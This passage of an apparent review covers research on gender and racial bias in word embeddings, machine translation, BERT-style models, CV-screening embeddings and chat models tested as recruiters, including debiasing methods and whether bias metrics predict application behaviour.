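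Instruction training therefore helped a lot. It raised the third model's accuracy for women from 23% to 52%, although accuracy for men fell to 73%, from 81% for Llama 2. All three models have 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages probably don't describe the best models of 2026.

The same default appears when systems have to choose an English pronoun. *Translate With Care* (2025) tested sentences that gave no gender and found that Google Translate used "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%. GPT-4 used a neutral pronoun in only 2.5% of these cases. A version of mBART trained on similar examples did so in 93%, so training can change the default.

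With a language model, the tag can be part of the prompt. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) added "the speaker is female" or "the speaker is male" to the prompt and tested GPT-3.5 on sentences from TED talks.

| | Spanish | French | Italian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, gender not stated | 54.0% | 56.7% | 51.9% |
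| GPT-3.5, gender stated in the prompt | 96.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Small NLLB-200 model, gender not stated | 53.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Small NLLB-200 model, "MALE:" or "FEMALE:" before the text | 77.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |

The percentages cover only the gendered words that a program could match with the reference (64% to 77% of them for GPT-3.5 with the prompt), but the improvement is far too large to be an artefact of the scoring. The percentages are also better evidence than BLEU that stating the speaker's gender works, because they measure gender directly. The comparison with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, is less informative about tagging because Lee and colleagues only put the labels in front of the text, whereas Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained their systems to use them.

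Stating one person's gender in a prompt can also make the translation less accurate for someone else in the sentence. Lee and colleagues used WinoMT sentences in which a pronoun gives one person's gender, and told GPT-3.5 that the other person had the opposite gender. In Spanish, its accuracy for the person with the pronoun fell from 62% to 39%. When the prompt stated both people's genders, accuracy rose to 84% for the person with the pronoun and was 91% for the other. GPT-3.5 is long outdated, but anyone using such prompts would do well to state the gender of everyone in the sentence.

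### Where the label comes from

Speakers' genders are unusually easy to identify in the European Parliament, because its members are public figures and its records name every speaker. Even so, the data that Vanmassenhove and colleagues used included predicted genders for members, so some labels may be wrong. Most text comes with no information about who wrote it. Labelling the gender of every person in a sentence takes even more work, and *ConGA* (2026) offers guidelines for annotators.

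Guessing gender from names is easy but unreliable. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. A tag also makes a wrong guess more consistent, because the system then applies it to every adjective that describes the speaker. If the program has no good evidence of the speaker's gender, it would be better to leave the tag out or ask.

For spoken language, a program can guess the speaker's gender from the voice. *Streaming Speaker Change Detection and Gender Classification for Transducer-Based Multi-Talker Speech Translation* (2025) reports 98.9% accuracy at labelling the speaker's gender in each piece of the output. Even with a high average accuracy, a classifier could consistently mislabel people whose voices don't match the patterns it uses, such as some transgender people.

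Asking users for their gender avoids guesswork but creates a privacy problem. A translation service that stores each user's gender holds personal information it didn't need before, and a transgender person may not want every translated message to reveal their gender. A setting that applies to one translation and isn't saved would reduce the risk. It would also suit users who are translating someone else's words, as is often the case.

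The tags are usually limited to FEMALE and MALE, which leaves no correct option for a speaker who is neither a woman nor a man. Adding a third tag helps only if the target language has a corresponding form.

### Offering both forms

A service doesn't need to know the speaker's gender if it shows both translations. Google Translate began to do this for Turkish sentences in 2018. Turkish "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", but the service had previously shown only the masculine version. Johnson (2018) describes the new method in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*. A classifier first checked whether the Turkish sentence was gender-neutral. If it was, the system translated it once with a feminine tag, once with a masculine tag and once with no tag. It showed both gendered versions only if they were identical apart from gender.

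The tags produced the requested gender 99% of the time, but users saw both versions for only about 60% of the eligible sentences. The tags often changed other words too, such as "really" to "actually", because the system had learned feminine and masculine translations from different texts. This supports Vanmassenhove and colleagues' observation that gender labels affect word choice.

Google replaced the tagging method two years later with one that Johnson (2020) describes in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*. The new system translates the sentence once without a tag, and a second program rewrites only the gendered words. Google's engineers trained the second program on English sentences with swapped pronouns, much like the swapped text used to train less biased embeddings. For Turkish, the new system made an unsupported choice of gender 95% less often than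 the original one-answer system, while the tagging method did so 60% less often. According to Google's undated help page, both forms are available for single words in several languages, but for short phrases and sentences in fewer languages.

Two versions aren't enough when a sentence mentions several people. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four possible Spanish translations, and a sentence with n people of unknown gender has 2ⁿ. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, trained systems at Apple to produce one translation with a choice at each gendered phrase:

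(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

The system also links each choice to a person in the English sentence. The first two choices refer to the secretary, so picking "la secretaria" also selects "enojada". The user can choose the boss's gender separately. Word-level gender tags still help create the masculine and feminine versions for the training data.

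Another option is to avoid gendered words altogether. A French translator can render "I am happy that..." as "je me réjouis que...", which is the same for every speaker. *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (2025) tested whether translation systems would use easily available neutral forms when the English was ambiguous, and found that most didn't. Even a deliberate singular "they" led to neutral translations in only a handful of systems.

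In *Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?*, Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Göldner (2025) had three language models translate Amazon reviews into two Slavic languages, with and without an instruction to use neutral wording to reduce gender bias. The instruction made the first-person forms less biased but also introduced a number of errors.

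## Do the stereotypes reach applications and today's models?

Stereotypes in embeddings reach applications, but bias scores computed from the vectors poorly predict how an application will treat people. Hard debiasing has narrowed the gender gap in one application and widened it in another. Contextual models also contain stereotypes, although chat models can be biased in the opposite direction. In a 2026 test of hiring decisions, most of the newer models slightly favoured women and Black applicants.

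### From a vector to a decision

An application takes word vectors as input and learns from training examples which patterns in the vectors predict the right answer. A coreference system, for instance, works out whom a pronoun refers to. Its training text has many cases where "he" refers to a king or a father and hardly any where "he" refers to a queen, so the system can learn to match pronouns with nouns whose vectors lean toward the same gender. If the vector for "secretary" leans female, the system becomes less likely to link that word to "he".

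WinoBias, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, tests for this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, give this example:

- The physician hired the secretary because **he** was overwhelmed with clients.
- The physician hired the secretary because **she** was overwhelmed with clients.

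The pronoun refers to the physician in both sentences, since the physician is the one with clients. A system that relies on stereotypes gets the first sentence right but wrongly links "she" to the secretary in the second. The bias score is the system's performance on stereotyped sentences minus its performance on the swapped ones. WinoBias also has easier sentences, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", where grammar alone determines the answer.

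GN-GloVe and hard debiasing both narrowed the gap on the harder sentences. The researchers changed only the vectors, so the narrower gap is good evidence that stereotypes in an embedding can affect an application's output.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

Recruitment software often has to infer someone's occupation from a text. To study this, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues collected about 397,000 short online biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations and the person's gender. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a neural network to predict occupations from these biographies, using several versions of GloVe.

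They measured bias as the gap between how often the network correctly identified men's occupations and how often it correctly identified women's. If it identified 80% of the male surgeons and 70% of the female ones, the gap for surgeons would be 10 points. The figures below are averages over the 28 occupations. They also trained a second classifier to recover each person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography.

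| Input | Occupations correct | Gender gap | Gender recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| GloVe, with gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the gap about 30% wider. Prost and colleagues argue that this happened because it makes a person's gender easier to detect. About 95% of the words in a biography are gender-neutral, and in ordinary GloVe their small, varied gender components partly mask the gender of words such as "she" and "his". Hard debiasing removes these components but leaves the gender of "she" and "his" in place, so the network can more easily identify the person's gender and learn that most nurses in this data are women.

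Strong debiasing removes the gender direction from every word, even gendered ones, so "he" and "she" get the same vector. This reduced the gap by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. It also removed nearly all the gender information that could be removed without hiding the occupation. Someone who knew only each person's occupation and guessed the more common gender in that occupation would be right about 63% of the time, based on the dataset's counts, which is close to the 66% in the table.

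Hard debiasing therefore helped with coreference but did harm with biographies. A WinoBias sentence tests whether the system links a pronoun to an occupation word, so removing gender from the occupation word helps. In a biography, the pronouns are part of the evidence about the person, and removing gender from the other words makes the pronouns stand out more. Anyone who deploys debiased vectors would have to test them in the application itself.

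### Do embedding scores predict bias in applications?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in applications. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, then made many versions of each, some less biased than the original and some more biased.

They removed some of the stereotyped sentences from the training text to reduce bias, or some of the counter-stereotyped ones to increase it. They also used Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves chosen pairs of words in a finished embedding closer together or further apart. They left out hard debiasing because it hardly changes which words group together. For each version, they calculated the WEAT effect size, trained an application on the vectors and measured how much better it worked for one group than for another.

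| Application | Bias tested | Correlation with WEAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coreference, English | gender | moderate and positive for word2vec, none for fastText |
| Hate speech detection, English | gender | none overall |
| Hate speech detection, Spanish | gender | none positive, one moderate and negative |
| Hate speech detection, Spanish | migrants | no overall trend |

In English hate speech detection, the gap in how many hateful tweets the system caught tended to shrink as WEAT fell with Attract-Repel, but to grow as WEAT fell with edited training text. The gap in precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hateful) also depended on the embedding. With the original fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

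These results undermine the usual evidence for debiasing. A lower WEAT score matters in practice mainly if software built on the vectors will treat people more equally. If WEAT and the application's bias are unrelated, a method can greatly reduce the score and leave the application just as unfair, or make it worse. Prost and colleagues' hard-debiased vectors are an example, since they would score close to zero on DirectBias by construction.

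Katô and Miyao object that the comparison was unfair because of how it used WEAT. The standard tests cover careers, mathematics and science, while WinoBias covers particular jobs such as physician and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and took WEAT's word lists from the application's test data.

With these matched lists, the correlations between WEAT and the WinoBias gap ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists. For hate speech, even matched lists gave correlations of only −0.23 to 0.33, for both gender and race. Katô and Miyao suggest that whether a tweet is hateful depends on more than the hateful words in it, so associations between single words can't predict the system's mistakes.

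The high correlations come from an experiment in which Katô and Miyao moved the vectors for the WinoBias occupations and pronouns, along with similar words, and then measured those same occupations and pronouns. When they used the standard lists, they had also moved a different set of words. The experiment usefully confirms that moving "physician" towards "she" changes how a system handles physicians. It doesn't show that a good WEAT score on one list of jobs predicts fair treatment for jobs outside that list. Even when the matched WEAT score was zero, a WinoBias gap of about 10 points remained.

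*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence in language models. A measure of bias inside the models had correlated strongly with bias in an application when researchers computed both on the same data. When the internal measure was computed on WinoBias sentences instead, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias.

### What changes when vectors depend on context?

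WEAT needs one fixed vector per word, which a contextual model doesn't have. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which Chandler May and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead puts each word into a bland sentence such as "This is a nurse" and compares the sentence vectors. May and colleagues found mixed signs of bias in models such as ELMo and BERT, and warned against taking a low score as proof that a model is unbiased.

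The result of such a test depends on choices that don't arise with a static table, including the wording of the sentence, the layer of the model, and whether to use the vector of the word or of the whole sentence. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that the templates and the choice of vector changed the results. It also compared several measures with bias in biography classification. Some, including a variant of WEAT, correlated strongly with that bias, and others much less. But the comparison covered only five models, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

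Other tests use a model's predictions instead of its vectors. CrowS-Pairs, for example, compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. Models generally gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

A single gender direction also transfers poorly, partly because a contextual vector should contain gender in some sentences. In "she is a plumber", for example, a good model should represent the plumber as a woman. To test whether a model does this, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a small BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, then trained a linear classifier to tell the vectors of female words from those of male words. The classifier was right about 92% of the time. The most informative of the vector's 768 coordinates was enough for 77% accuracy, but removing it made almost no difference,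 so gender information is spread across many coordinates.

They then gave the model 5,148 sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber) and checked whether the occupation's vector lay on the side matching the subject's gender. Many Dutch job titles have a form with a female ending ("verpleegster", nurse) and an unmarked form that people use for everyone ("verpleger").

| Subject | Form of the occupation | Stereotype fits the subject | Stereotype doesn't fit |
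| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man | unmarked | 93% | 40% |
| Woman | female ending | 97% | 83% |
| Woman | unmarked | 60% | 9% |

When a sentence described a woman in a typically male job using a job noun without a female ending, the vector for the job lay on the male side 91% of the time. A female ending affected the vector much more than the word "woman" in the same sentence did.

Larger models may not ignore context to this extent. The Dutch books contained about 26 million words, less than 1% of what Google used for the original BERT, and a model needs many examples to learn how context changes a word's meaning. The unmarked nouns are also historically masculine, so part of the male lean reflects Dutch grammar. The test measured only the occupation's vector. A translation system could still get the person's gender from the vector for "vrouw", so Klein and colleagues limit their conclusion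 to the model's internal representations.

### Can training on balanced text fix a contextual model?

Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, tried to reduce bias in finished BERT models by training them further on gender-swapped sentences. They blanked out the pronoun in 51 sentences such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer", and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "he" and "she" for each of 60 occupations. Their score for a set of N sentences and M occupations is

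MALoR = (1/M) Σ | (1/N) Σ log₂ [P(he) / P(she)] |

The inner sum runs over the sentences and the outer sum over the occupations. A score of 0 means the two pronouns are equally likely on average for every occupation, and a score of 1 means one is typically twice as likely as the other.

For each pair of terms, the researchers took about 3,200 news sentences that contained one of the terms and one of the occupations, added a gender-swapped version of each sentence, and trained a separate copy of the model on the combined set.

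| Model | "he" / "she" | "his" / "her" | Male / female names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, before | 1.27 | 2.51 | 1.37 |
| BERT-base, after | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large, before | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.82 |
| BERT-large, after | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

In BERT-base, the typical ratio between "he" and "she" fell from about 2.4 to about 1.06. This is a large change for so little training text, but the test used the same 60 occupations as the training sentences, so the results don't show whether the training would help with other occupations.

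Hossain and colleagues also tested the models on one application, judging whether film reviews are positive or negative. BERT-base's accuracy stayed at about 92%, which suggests that the training did no general damage. But nobody measured whether any application treated women and men more equally afterwards, and it is unsafe to assume that one did, because bias scores are only weakly linked to bias in applications.

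Names may make stereotypes particularly hard to remove from contextual models. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* found that occupations still clustered by gender stereotype after every method it tried. Hiding typically male and female names during training worked slightly better than removing gendered words, which fits the finding that swapping names helps in static embeddings.

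### Ranking CVs with text embeddings

Modern search software uses text-embedding models, which turn a whole document into one vector. A recruiter's system can embed a job advertisement and thousands of CVs, then shortlist the CVs with the highest cosine similarity to the advertisement. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three such models built on the language model Mistral-7B.

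The researchers used 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different first names at the top of the same CVs, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. For each model and occupation, they selected the 10% of CVs most similar to each job description and tested whether one group of names appeared significantly more often than the other.

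| Names compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White / Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male / female | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men / White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women / Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women / Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men / Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

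These are percentages of tests, so they don't show how many fewer Black applicants would make a shortlist. The result for Black men is very consistent, though. The result for gender is harder to interpret because men's names did better overall, but women's names did better more often when Wilson and Caliskan compared men's and women's names within each race.

The result for race depends on how common the names are. To imitate the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in web text as the Black men's names. When they used White names that were equally rare, the pattern reversed, and Black names were favoured in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the racial preference may therefore be a preference for common names, like the frequency effects in static embeddings. A system with this preference would still put many Black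 applicants at a disadvantage, because their names are rarer.

A newer experiment supports Parasurama and Sedoc's finding that a CV can reveal gender even without names. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 synthetic CVs with short biographies, and trained a classifier to predict gender from nine kinds of embedding. These are four of them:

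| Embedding | Original biographies | Names, pronouns and titles removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fastText | 98.5% | 74.5% |
| GloVe | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 77.4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% | 80.2% |

The vectors from OpenAI's large model revealed the most about gender after the edit, probably because they contain more information of every kind. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also trained their scoring program to hide gender while it predicted an applicant's suitability. This made the scores fairer mainly when the biographies still contained names and pronouns, so they recommend using it in addition to editing the text.

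A general change in an embedding model is easy to mistake for a change in bias. In October 2026, *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* measured how similar women's and men's biographies were within each profession. In the multilingual model E5, the average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.60 after knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's output. The paper counts this drop as an increase in bias, and a test of stereotyped sentences gives that interpretation some support.

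But the fall was unstable and sometimes reversed when the audit first subtracted the average vector or removed the directions of greatest variation. The measure also has no baseline, such as the change in similarity between two women's biographies. If they became less similar by the same amount, the change would have nothing to do with gender.

The audit's argument about statistics is more convincing. An earlier version of its analysis treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent observations, although each biography appeared in thousands of pairs. As a result, a trivial difference of 0.0046 had a p-value of almost zero.

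### Chat models as recruiters

A chat model can read a CV and give a verdict, so researchers can test it as they would a human recruiter. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of invented applicants who differed only in their names, for about 6,000 real job advertisements. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The table shows the gap in "yes" answers for five of the models, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap that remains significant after correction for the number of models tested.

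| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White applicants slightly more than human recruiters had in a large field experiment (1.6 points). None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White applicants, and none of the 12 with results for gender significantly favoured men. The largest gaps in the other direction were 3.0 points in favour of Black applicants (Llama-3.1-8B) and 5.8 points in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku).

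Gao and colleagues think that later training to make the models behave well reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their evidence about 2023 comes from a single model. Such training would help explain why chat models differ from the text-embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested, since developers train embedding models to find relevant documents, not to give acceptable answers. A model that favours Black applicants or women still treats people unequally.

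Other tests give less clear-cut results, partly because the models' tasks differ. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same CVs with and without names. Adding a name, whether a man's or a woman's, lowered one Gemini model's scores for an underqualified applicant and raised one Claude model's scores for a qualified applicant. Comparing only men's names with women's would not reveal these effects.

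*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in advertisements from 1 to 10. When the wording subtly signalled exclusion, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black job seekers (6.8 for both women and men). Within each racial group, women's and men's ratings differed by at most 0.16. The low ratings may reflect a correct prediction that such wording puts Black applicants off, rather than prejudice.

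Bias can also enter before anyone makes a decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) changed only the applicant's name on a CV and found that language models framed their summaries differently. A recruiter who read only the summary could not notice this. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) put names from five ethnic groups into 211 otherwise identical descriptions of people and found stereotyped differences in how models labelled them. It used the names most distinctive of each group, so less distinctive names may have a smaller effect.

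### Where static embeddings remain in use

The clearest current use of static embeddings is studying texts. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend against using WEAT to judge software, but still consider it a good tool for describing bias in human writing. The problems with seed words and word frequency still affect the work of a historian who compares decades of newspapers, but the weak correlations don't, because the historian isn't predicting what an application will do.

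Static vectors also remain an option for screening CVs, as in Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys' comparison. *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-learning-powered Automated Resume Screening* (2023) used word2vec to match CVs with job postings from China, India and Malaysia, and found evident bias by national origin. Giving less weight to words that revealed an applicant's origin made the matching fairer and more accurate. Prost and colleagues' warning about hard debiasing applies directly to systems like these.

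The static table in a language model's first layer can also affect bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jesse Vig and colleagues, which found that this layer affected gender bias in generated text more than any other. Newer models have many more layers and much more training after the first stage, so editing the table alone probably wouldn't change their decisions predictably.
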